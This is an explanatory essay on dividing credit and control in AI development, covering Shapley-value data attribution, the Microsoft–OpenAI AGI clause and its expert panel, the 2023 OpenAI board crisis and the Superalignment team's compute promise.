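In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint gain among the members of a group. Members are imagined joining one at a time, and each member's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. The average is needed because the amount a member adds depends on who has already joined.

Suppose a lab and a compute provider can together produce a model worth 60. With a safety group the model is worth 100, and every other combination is worth nothing. The three can join in six orders. The safety group adds 40 in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four, so its share is the average, 80/6, or 13.3. The lab adds 100 in the two orders where it comes last, 60 when it joins the provider before the safety group does, and nothing otherwise. Its share is 260/6, or 43.3, and the provider's is the same.

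These shares add up to the whole gain. Members who always add the same amount get the same share, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and shares calculated for two separate tasks can be summed. Shapley proved that no other rule has all these properties, which is why many researchers treat his rule as the standard of fairness.

If a regulator forbids deployment without safety work, the lab and the provider can no longer produce anything by themselves, so all three members are indispensable and each gets 33.3. The safety group's share is now two and a half times as large, although its work is the same. The lab could try to reduce that share by claiming that it would have done most of the testing itself. If the lab and the provider could have reached 90 without the safety group, the group's share would be only 3.3. Nobody can observe what the two would have produced alone, so whoever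 estimates that value largely decides the division.

The partners also cannot all receive everything they add. The project would lose 100 without the lab, 100 without the provider and 40 without the safety group. These losses total 240, but there is only a gain of 100 to share, so no division can give all three more than 42 per cent of what they add. The ceiling can be far lower in larger groups. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), which models bargaining over trade agreements among 80 economies, puts it at 5.7 per cent. In that model, ten economies with the power to block the package would receive the whole surplus if the bargainers were patient, and the Shapley value gives nearly the same result. Kazakhstan's Shapley share is 3.7 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent on proportional terms, because the others can hardly do without it. A Shapley share therefore reflects the power to block a deal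 as well as the amount of useful work.

### Valuing data within one training run

*Data Shapley* (2019), by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, applied the Shapley value to machine learning. The members are sources of training data, and the gain is the trained model's score on a test. The Shapley value splits the credit between sources that supply the same data. Removing one source at a time and measuring how far the score falls would be simpler, but it fails when sources overlap. If two hospitals supply identical records, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both would be valued at zero, even if the model is useless without at least one of them.

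An exact calculation requires training the model on every combination of sources, which for 20 sources means more than a million training runs. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the values during the one run the lab would do anyway.

A lab trains a model in many small steps. At each step, it feeds the model a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which lists how the error on that example would change if each weight rose slightly. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Wang and colleagues also compute the gradient for a validation example, which represents what the model should be good at. They multiply each training example's gradient by the validation gradient, weight by weight, then add up the products and scale the sum by the step size. The result estimates how much the training example reduced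 the validation error at that step. The example's value is the sum of these estimates over the whole run.

In a model with two weights, a step size of 0.01 and a validation gradient of (2, 1), a training example with gradient (1, 1) gets credit for reducing the error by 0.01 × (2 + 1), or 0.03. An example with gradient (−1, 1) gets −0.01, because it slightly increased the error. At this level of approximation the effects add up, so we don't need to average over orders. A more exact version includes a term for interactions between examples in the batch, which lowers the value of an example that resembles many others.

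Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards. The simple version ran at almost the speed of normal training, and its errors in predicting the effect of a training step were generally below 10 per cent. The more exact version ran at about half the normal speed, with errors generally below 4 per cent. About 16 per cent of the training texts had negative values, and a model retrained without such texts needed about a quarter fewer steps to reach the same test error. The method also detected influence that did not involve copying. When a validation text shared only a topic with a training text, the method still ranked that training text around 142nd out of 320,000, while a method that compares words ranked it near 21,000th.

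The effects add up because the steps are small. Suppose output is the product of two inputs, each equal to 10, so output is 100. If both inputs rise by 0.1, output rises by 2.01. Each input accounts for 1 of that increase, and only 0.01 comes from the two together. But removing either input entirely would reduce output to zero. Wang and colleagues' method divides the small gains. It takes the model's state at the start of each step as given, although all the data have shaped that state, so it cannot be used to determine how the model would have turned out if the hospital had never joined.

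### How far to trust the values

Labs rarely train large models with the plain procedure that Wang and colleagues assumed. Most use Adam or a variant, which adjusts the step for each weight using earlier gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the same data was valued under both procedures by retraining, the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. The lab's choice of procedure, which it makes alone, could therefore completely change a data owner's payment. The paper's valuation method for Adam keeps 95 per cent of normal training speed, and its values have a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects of single steps.

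The effect of data on a whole training run is harder to predict than its effect on a single step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method by leaving an example out of one step, repeating the rest of the training and measuring the final error. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2, but 0.28 to 0.67 for the larger Llama 3.2-1B. A data owner ranked low by such a measure would have good grounds to dispute the payment. A method called MAGIC computes influence exactly by working backwards through the entire run, but according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it must do this separately for every prediction of interest.

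More accurate estimates would not settle which effect of the data to measure. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that the effects of removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing the whole data mixture are separate questions, and that answering one does not answer the others. The scores of single documents also do not add up to the effect of a group, which matters to a hospital that supplies a hundred thousand records. In an experiment they cite, Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic output to particular training documents, but removing the 10 per cent with the highest scores cut toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Matlin and colleagues also warn against using past contribution to predict future value, since a model may already have learned what the data can teach it. A contract that priced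 next year's records by last year's scores would make this mistake.

Contributors can also manipulate the measure. In the example where all three members are indispensable, suppose the lab splits into two companies that each hold something essential. Each of the four members then receives 25, so the lab collects 50 instead of 33.3. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, proved that no payment rule can both follow the Shapley value exactly for the members who register and always make such splitting unprofitable. They propose grouping identical or very similar data before calculating the shares. In their synthetic tests, owners who submitted copies under several names earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary rule and 0.96 times under the new one. An owner can still evade the grouping by dividing a data set into parts that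 do not overlap, so somebody has to investigate who owns what, and the contributors have to trust that person's findings.

### Compute, safety research and deployment

Data Shapley compares models trained by the same procedure on different data. It can't value the model's design or the computing power used in training, because both are part of that procedure. It also can't value deployment, which happens after training ends. Safety researchers get credit only for work that takes the form of training examples, so an evaluation that persuades the lab to postpone a launch gets none, even though it may be worth more than any of those examples.

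Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, extend the method to services such as removing duplicates and checking labels. They object that the standard calculation averages over orders that could never occur, such as synthetic data arriving before the data it was made from. Their alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, groups contributions in the order they were produced. Each group gets the value it adds to the groups before it, and its members divide that value by the ordinary Shapley rule.

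This gives very different shares in the first example. If the lab and the provider come first, they get 30 each and the safety group gets 40, three times its ordinary Shapley share. If the safety research comes first, perhaps because the lab designed the model around it, the safety group gets nothing and the others get 50 each. Records of the production process can establish the order for synthetic data, but safety work goes on before, during and after training, so the parties would have to negotiate its place. When the order is uncertain, Zheng and colleagues calculate how much the shares vary across the structures that are consistent with the evidence. This shows the parties how much is in dispute, but they still have to settle it themselves.

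### Separate modules in FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these difficulties by changing how the model is built. It uses a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each word or part of a word to the experts that suit it. A developer normally trains the experts and the router together on all the data, but in FlexOlmo each owner trains an expert locally.

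1. The developer trains an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on public web text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert, which starts as a duplicate of the public one, and trains it on private data. The public expert and the layers that all experts share stay frozen, so every owner's expert learns to work with the same partner.
3. The owner also produces a router vector, a list of numbers that summarises what its documents are about.
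4. The developer puts the experts side by side and stacks the vectors to form one router. The model then works without further training, although a short round on public documents that resemble the private ones improves it slightly.
5. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert and vector. The rest of the model keeps working without retraining.

Shi and colleagues simulated the private owners with data sets they had collected themselves. Their main comparison combined public text with mathematics, code and educational material.

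| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

In the smaller test, FlexOlmo achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from joint training on the same data, and did slightly better than joint training with the same compute. A larger version with seven simulated owners raised the average on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4, but Shi and colleagues did not compare it with a jointly trained model. Their abstract reports an average improvement of 41 per cent, but these averages rose by only 30 per cent in the smaller test and 24 per cent in the larger one. When they deleted the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks.

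Separate modules also reduce the computation needed to calculate Shapley values among the owners. Seven owners can form 128 combinations, and the developer can test each by switching experts off instead of training 128 models. A contract based on this calculation seems feasible for data holders who trust the developer and agree on the tests.

### What the modules leave inseparable

On nine multiple-choice tests in the smaller comparison, the public model scored 68.4, no private expert scored above 64 on its own, and the combined model scored 71.0. Some of this apparent synergy may come from how Shi and colleagues tested the experts. *FlexMoRE* (2026) points out that they scored each one without the public expert it had learned to work alongside. But even with better tests, the owners would have to divide gains that only their combination produces and agree on a share for the public model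 and the compute behind it. Every private expert needs the public model's shared layers to run, so whoever controls those layers is indispensable in the Shapley calculation.

Contributions are harder to separate in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to this stage, with modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Freezing all the shared layers no longer worked. The tool-use module scored 20.3 with those layers frozen, against 46.4 when it could change the layers that handle incoming and outgoing words. The researchers therefore let modules change shared layers, then averaged the changed versions. The average includes changes from every contributor that altered a layer, so deleting a module does not remove all the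 effects of its data unless the developer also recalculates the average without it.

Their results also show how much the order matters in practice. The safety module added about 43 points to the safety score when it was the only addition to the original model (from 51 to 95), but 19 when it came after the other three (from 75 to 94). The other modules had already improved safety, apparently because their training included general instruction data. The mathematics module lowered the score to 43 when trained on mathematics alone, but raised it to 73 when the general data was mixed in. Whoever supplied the general data therefore has a claim to part of the credit for safety.

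The choice of tests matters as much. Adding the safety module last raised the average over seven categories of tests from 46.5 to 49.1. The average over the six categories other than safety fell from 41.8 to 41.6, so a contract that paid for capability alone would have given the safety team nothing.

FlexOlmo improves the bargaining position of a data holder. A hospital can ask for its module back even after training, although this protects it only if the developer deletes its copy. This also creates a new hold-up risk, because the hospital could threaten to withdraw the module after a deployer has built a product around it. The data do not stay completely private either. In an extraction test on the mathematics data, Shi and colleagues recovered close copies of 0.7 per cent of the documents they tried, compared with 0.1 per cent from a model that had not been trained on them. *MetaMoE* (2026)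 adds that the router vector reveals the average of the numerical summaries of an owner's private documents.

### Why a fair share may not be enough

If each supplier's records improve the model by an amount that does not depend on the others, the lab can measure what each supplier adds and pay its full value without a mediator. The lab can also do this when the suppliers' data overlap, because each supplier's data then adds less to the rest than it would alone, and the payments come to less than the total gain. A market for many similar data sets may need little more than an accurate way to measure contributions and a reliable check on suppliers' identities.

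Contributions that depend on one another are harder to reward. In the earlier example of Holmström's theorem, all three members are indispensable, so the Shapley value gives each a third of the output. Under that same equal split, each member stopped at a third of the best effort. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) uses the Shapley value to predict how parties would divide returns that no contract had settled. This division helps explain why the parties in their theory underinvest.

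The rule also ignores what members spend. Suppose that, in the project worth 100, the lab must spend 38, the provider 30 and the safety group 20. The total cost is 88, so the project is worthwhile. But under the ordinary Shapley division the safety group would get only 13.3, less than the 20 it must spend, so it would not join. If a regulator makes safety work compulsory, each member gets 33.3, and the lab would not join because it would lose 4.7. A division of 42, 34 and 24 would give each member a profit of 4.

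The parties could agree to that division in a contract that reimburses all costs and splits the remaining 12 by the Shapley rule. An auditor can check the provider's bill for chips and electricity, but can check only the safety group's hours, not its effort. Once the group has been paid for those hours, it keeps only a third of whatever a more careful search would add.

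## Microsoft and OpenAI on who decides that AGI has been reached

Partners who cannot measure what each has contributed can still agree that their rights will change after a particular event. Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, chose the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. At first, OpenAI alone could decide whether AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies announced that independent experts would check OpenAI's decision, and in April 2026 they stopped tying payments to that decision. The expert panel would have been a narrow mediating body, with power over a single question on which billions of dollars a year depended.

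### What the two companies had committed

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had also given the lab cheaper computing early on, expecting publicity in return. Other potential investors had declined to invest. The Next Web, covering the same trial, reported that Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM, which had lost its lead in computing to younger firms. Microsoft later built OpenAI's models into its own products, so losing access to later models would have been expensive.

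OpenAI in turn relied on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* described OpenAI as "more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse". Besides Microsoft, only Amazon and Google could have met OpenAI's computing needs, and OpenAI was not free to look for another provider.

### OpenAI's board as the judge

When the partnership began in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. This was meant to keep a company like Microsoft from misusing a machine as capable as a person. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this wording alongside OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

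Willison also cites a report by The Information that an unpublished 2023 agreement contained a second definition. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test has little to do with intelligence, but it protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI was able to pay it in full. The companies could still disagree about whether the test had been met, because somebody had to judge whether a system could earn the money before it had done so.

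OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether AGI had been reached, and it had a stake in the answer. That power could affect the partnership even if the board never used it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

Microsoft could also pressure OpenAI, which needed Microsoft's consent to change its corporate form. In June 2025 The Decoder cited a report that Microsoft was withholding consent because it wanted the AGI clause removed. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete the change by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft could therefore block new money that OpenAI needed, while OpenAI could threaten the value of what Microsoft had already invested.

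### A panel to check the claim

Microsoft and OpenAI reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported its change of corporate form and received a stake of roughly 27 per cent, valued at about $135 billion. It would still be up to OpenAI to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Only some of Microsoft's rights depended on the panel's verdict.

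| Term | If the panel confirmed AGI | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Runs through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Runs through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence, and of Azure as host for OpenAI's API | Ends | Continues |
| Access to research methods | Ends | Runs through 2030 |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | End, once it has paid what it already owes | Continue, with no announced end date |

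An API lets other companies' software use a model. Research methods meant the confidential techniques OpenAI uses to develop its systems, along with models intended only for research or internal use, but not model weights or architecture. After a verdict, Microsoft could therefore have kept selling OpenAI's new models without being told how OpenAI made them.

Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* put the revenue share at about 20 per cent. If, for example, OpenAI earned $50 billion a year, each year's delay of the verdict would move $10 billion from OpenAI to Microsoft, although the October agreement allowed OpenAI to spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft owns 27 per cent of OpenAI, so it would indirectly bear $2.7 billion of this cost and gain $7.3 billion overall. A single day's delay would move about $27 million. If the panel had five members,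 each paid $1 million, their combined fees would be less than a fifth of that.

A panel under this much pressure would have needed strong protection, but the companies never publicly explained what that would be. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that they had not said who would serve on the panel, what criteria it would apply or how they defined AGI. Since then, neither company appears to have named a member or disclosed who would choose the members and what evidence they would see, so the panel may never have existed outside the contract.

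Neither company called the panel a mediating body, so applying the six tests of impartiality to it is an interpretation. The announcement left open much of what the tests require. Members would have needed to have no financial ties to either company and to be barred from taking jobs with either one after ruling. They would also have needed access to unreleased models, because OpenAI might have based its claim on a system nobody outside the company had used.

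The panel could also rule only on declarations of AGI made by OpenAI, so Microsoft could not have asked it to assess a system that OpenAI chose not to declare. OpenAI would usually have wanted to declare, since a favourable verdict would have ended its payments. But it had at least one reason to wait, because until it declared AGI, the agreement limited the computing power Microsoft could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology.

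### Amazon and the limits of exclusivity

Under the October terms, a verdict that AGI had been reached was also the only way OpenAI could end Azure's exclusivity without Microsoft's consent. This mattered more as OpenAI looked for other suppliers. OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI could rent chips from anyone. It still could not sell its API through another company's cloud. According to heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*, OpenAI saw this restriction as an obstacle to its business with corporate customers, many of whom presumably buy their computing from Amazon or Google.

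In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own AI chips, and Amazon's cloud became the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. Foley (2026) wrote in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action.

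On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced the funding, the two companies said in a joint statement that their own agreement had not changed. According to the statement, published by Microsoft, Azure remained the exclusive host for "stateless" API calls, in which the server keeps no memory of earlier requests. This included calls that came through the partnership with Amazon. Microsoft would also receive its share of revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. The companies added that the contract's definition of AGI, which they did not publish, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged.

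Amazon's investment may have made the question of AGI more contentious. Reuters cited a report that a large part of the investment could depend on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving AGI. If so, declaring AGI could have brought in money from Amazon while ending payments to Microsoft, giving OpenAI two reasons to press the panel to confirm AGI quickly. Whatever the condition was, Amazon had completed the full investment by the end of July, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

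### Fixed dates instead of a verdict

The two companies amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026, six months after announcing the panel. OpenAI (2026) listed the new terms. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, although they will normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The list did not include Microsoft's access to research methods.

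Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that, in return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products. Particle News put the cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $38 billion. At the assumed $10 billion a year, OpenAI would reach the cap early in 2030 if it counts only payments made after the amendment. If OpenAI's revenue grew, it would reach the cap sooner and keep all of any further growth.

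An invented example shows why the two might have been able to agree on a sum only by trading exclusivity at the same time. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year until the panel confirmed AGI, which OpenAI expected in two years and Microsoft in four. OpenAI would expect to pay $20 billion and would refuse to replace the verdict with a larger fixed sum. Microsoft would expect to receive $40 billion and would refuse anything less. Suppose also that the freedom to use other clouds is worth $30 billion to OpenAI, and that granting it costs Microsoft $5 billion. OpenAI would then pay up to $50 billion for the package and Microsoft would accept $45 billion, so a deal becomes possible. OpenAI did seem to expect AGI sooner than Microsoft did. Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI a "near-term thing", while Nadella proposed judging success by whether the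 world economy was growing at 10 per cent a year.

OpenAI also had to consider prospective shareholders. According to *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026), it announced in June that it had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing, and analysts counted Microsoft's fifth of its revenue among its problems. Investors can estimate the cost of payments that stop in 2030 or at a known cap much more easily than the cost of payments that stop whenever a panel with no announced members reaches a verdict.

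### Was the question too vague for a panel?

The change may have been made because no panel could have determined whether AGI had been reached. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs. Early contracts were unclear about what they covered, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years. Later bonds have moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. The charter's definition of AGI has no such trigger, and it does not specify which people AI must outperform or how to count work that AI could do but that the law or customers still reserve for humans. Altman seems to have reached a similar conclusion about triggers, since he said OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop at AGI.

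The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 suggested what kind of dispute the companies had avoided. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, left it to others to decide whether Astra was AGI, but said "I think we're there". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Tech Trenches noted that the launch materials left out results for GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and probably its closest measure of what the charter describes. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to put Astra before the panel, and Microsoft would have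 had good reason to ask for the missing results.

Still, a panel can work even when the term it has to judge is vague. Reuters also gives the example of drug company mergers, where part of the price often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine by a certain date. Whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell is very debatable, although Reuters calls such triggers non-debatable. The trigger works because an agency that neither company appoints decides the question by applying published standards to the trial data. The AGI panel had no known equivalent of that independence, evidence or standards, so its failure to produce a verdict is weak evidence of what a well-designed panel could have done.

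The contract's definition may also have been clearer than the charter's. If the reported $100 billion profit test was still in force, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting more than in AI. OpenAI was still making losses in mid-2026, so a panel applying that test might well have rejected a claim based on Astra's abilities. Nobody can judge whether the question was too vague without reading the contract.

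Another explanation is that Microsoft and OpenAI depended less on each other by 2026, so they could accept simple dates. Microsoft had been free to pursue AGI without OpenAI since October 2025, and it was working with Anthropic. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described Microsoft's own advanced models a few weeks after the amendment. OpenAI had deals with Amazon and Google. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, saw the amendment partly as an acknowledgement that neither company was still a clear leader.

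The financial figures, however, suggest that Microsoft still relies on OpenAI for revenue. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year. In October, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) reported $10 billion for a single quarter, nearly 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue and about two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) bases the share in its title on Microsoft's filings.

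The two companies were doing more business than ever, but each had more alternatives if the other tried to force new terms. The risk of such hold-up depends more on the alternatives than on the amount of business. A lab that can train and sell its models on three clouds is less vulnerable to any one of them, and a cloud company that offers models from several labs can withstand a dispute with one.

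Looser ties probably explain the April amendment better than vagueness does, but the October agreement had already made the panel much less important. Under the original clause, a declaration of AGI could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology. The companies could not easily have replaced that decision with a fixed sum, because nobody knew what the technology would be worth. The October agreement secured the models for Microsoft through 2032 whatever the panel decided, so the verdict mainly determined how long OpenAI would pay and how long Azure would stay exclusive. The companies could negotiate both without paying experts or fighting over whom to appoint.

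Microsoft and OpenAI could also abolish the panel by agreement, because nobody else had a right to its verdict. This is harmless where only their own money is at stake, but the original clause was also supposed to keep AGI out of ordinary commercial control, and the April announcement did not replace it. In October OpenAI had at least said that Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI would come with "appropriate safety guardrails", but not who would decide what was appropriate. Astra went on sale through both Azure and Amazon's cloud, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, without anyone outside OpenAI first having to decide whether it was AGI.

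## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had the legal power to stop Astra's release on safety grounds, whether or not Astra counted as AGI. OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, a few months after the nonprofit's board tried and failed to use a much bigger power, the power to remove the chief executive. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

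### Formal control in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and its directors owed their duties to its stated purpose. When donations proved too small, OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries, sold stakes in them to investors and moved its employees into them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes the safeguards. Investors accepted a profit cap of up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI's website advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the whole group. Usually only a nonprofit's own directors or the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the directors' duties.

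This board looked strong on two of the six tests of impartiality, since no contributor appointed it and it had full legal authority over the model weights. But nobody had designed it to mediate. The directors Blair and Stout describe serve the people who contribute to a company, while OpenAI's directors served humanity and could in principle rule against every contributor at once, which made the board a mission guardian. A mediator that rules against one contributor can usually count on support from another, but a guardian may have no allies inside the project.

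OpenAI also depended on people the board did not control. Investors provided the money, and Microsoft provided the compute. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. The staff, who took part of their pay in shares, knew how to build and run the models.

### Who could leave in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They left Greg Brockman, the board's chair, out of the meeting. Brockman wrote that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, had told Altman the news on a video call (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

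Investors could not take back the money they had already put in, but they could withhold more. Some began to pull out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. That hurt the staff more than the board, because three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman held no shares, although the fourth, Sutskever, had a large stake.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Even Sutskever signed it. If they had gone, the nonprofit would have kept the model weights but lost nearly everyone who knew how to use them. Microsoft assured all the employees that it had jobs for them. It already had the servers and a licence to OpenAI's models, so it could have rebuilt much of the lab itself.

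A hypothetical example shows how much the job offer mattered. Suppose an employee's shares are worth 10 if OpenAI survives intact and nothing if most of the staff leave, while a job at Microsoft is worth 6. An employee who leaves alone gives up 4, and one who stays when everyone else leaves gives up 6, so each wants to do whatever the others do. A letter that commits people to leave only if the board refuses lets them find out what the others will do while giving up almost nothing. An offer to the entire staff removes the worry that Microsoft might hire only the best-known employees.

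The revolt at the grocery chain Market Basket lasted all summer. OpenAI's ended in four days, probably because a single employer was ready to hire all its staff.

Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left, and most of their replacements had held senior positions in government or the technology industry. The old board had failed the sixth test because the staff and Microsoft could together bypass it and lose little.

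### Safety or broken trust

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review for the new board. By OpenAI's summary, it also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The first reports had blamed a dispute over safety. According to anonymous sources cited by Fortune, Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to sell AI products and what OpenAI should do to limit harm to the public. Toner later said the aim of the dismissal had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

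The review is probably right about the immediate cause, since the directors gave much the same reason on the day. But it is weaker evidence than it could be, because the new directors commissioned it and OpenAI published only a summary. The two accounts are also closer than they look, because part-time directors learn about a model's safety mostly from the people who run the company. A board that can't believe its chief executive therefore can't oversee safety. Of the six tests, this case failed the one on access to the facts.

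Whatever the motive, the board was left without support because it gave no details. Its vague complaint about a lack of candour gave staff nothing to weigh against the value of their shares, whereas a specific warning about a dangerous model might have divided them.

### Equity and the power to leave

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses these events to argue that AI labs have guarded against the wrong people. It starts from a theory by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why public companies drop their social commitments. In the theory, a bidder offers shareholders a good price for a company it intends to run more profitably and less responsibly. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan may sell. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore adopt the profitable strategy before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales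 call this "amoral drift". The usual remedies take power away from shareholders.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limited their shareholders' power, but they also gave shares, or rights to future profits, to the employees and suppliers they could not do without. A salaried employee or ordinary creditor tends to prefer caution, because they may lose their job or the money they are owed if the company fails and gain little if it does very well. Shares make the same people more willing to take risks. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also do the company serious damage by leaving. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". Their stakes were large. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

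The events of November fit part of this argument well. Venture capital funds that had bought employees' shares also had money at risk, but the board gave way to people whose work OpenAI needed every day. The importance of the employees' own shares is less clear. Staff paid only in cash would also have worried about their employer collapsing, and some employees simply admired Altman or resented an unexplained decision. Market Basket's workers did not own the chain and still forced its board to back down. Being hard to replace seems to explain why the revolt worked, while equity may help explain why so few people refused to sign. Separating the two effects would require comparing the shareholdings of employees who signed with those of employees who did not. The chapter's account of what happened is also openly speculative.

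Microsoft is an awkward example of a superstakeholder. As an investor, it wanted OpenAI to do well, and its share price fell when the news broke. But it could also have benefited from OpenAI's collapse, because it might have hired the entire staff. A partner that could take over what remains of a failed joint project is arguably more dangerous than one that merely wants high profits, because a partner seeking profits at least needs the project to survive.

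The chapter suggests paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals over a period such as three years. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay, and some harms would appear long after the period ended. Another idea is to pay staff in cash, raised through bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps its social commitments, or through cheap loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon those commitments. The chapter concedes that few investors would buy such debt. Raising enough money this way looks close to impossible at OpenAI's scale, since the company raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026.

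### The compute promised to Superalignment

OpenAI's safety researchers also held equity and could leave, but they had far less influence than the staff as a whole. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over those four years.

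Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

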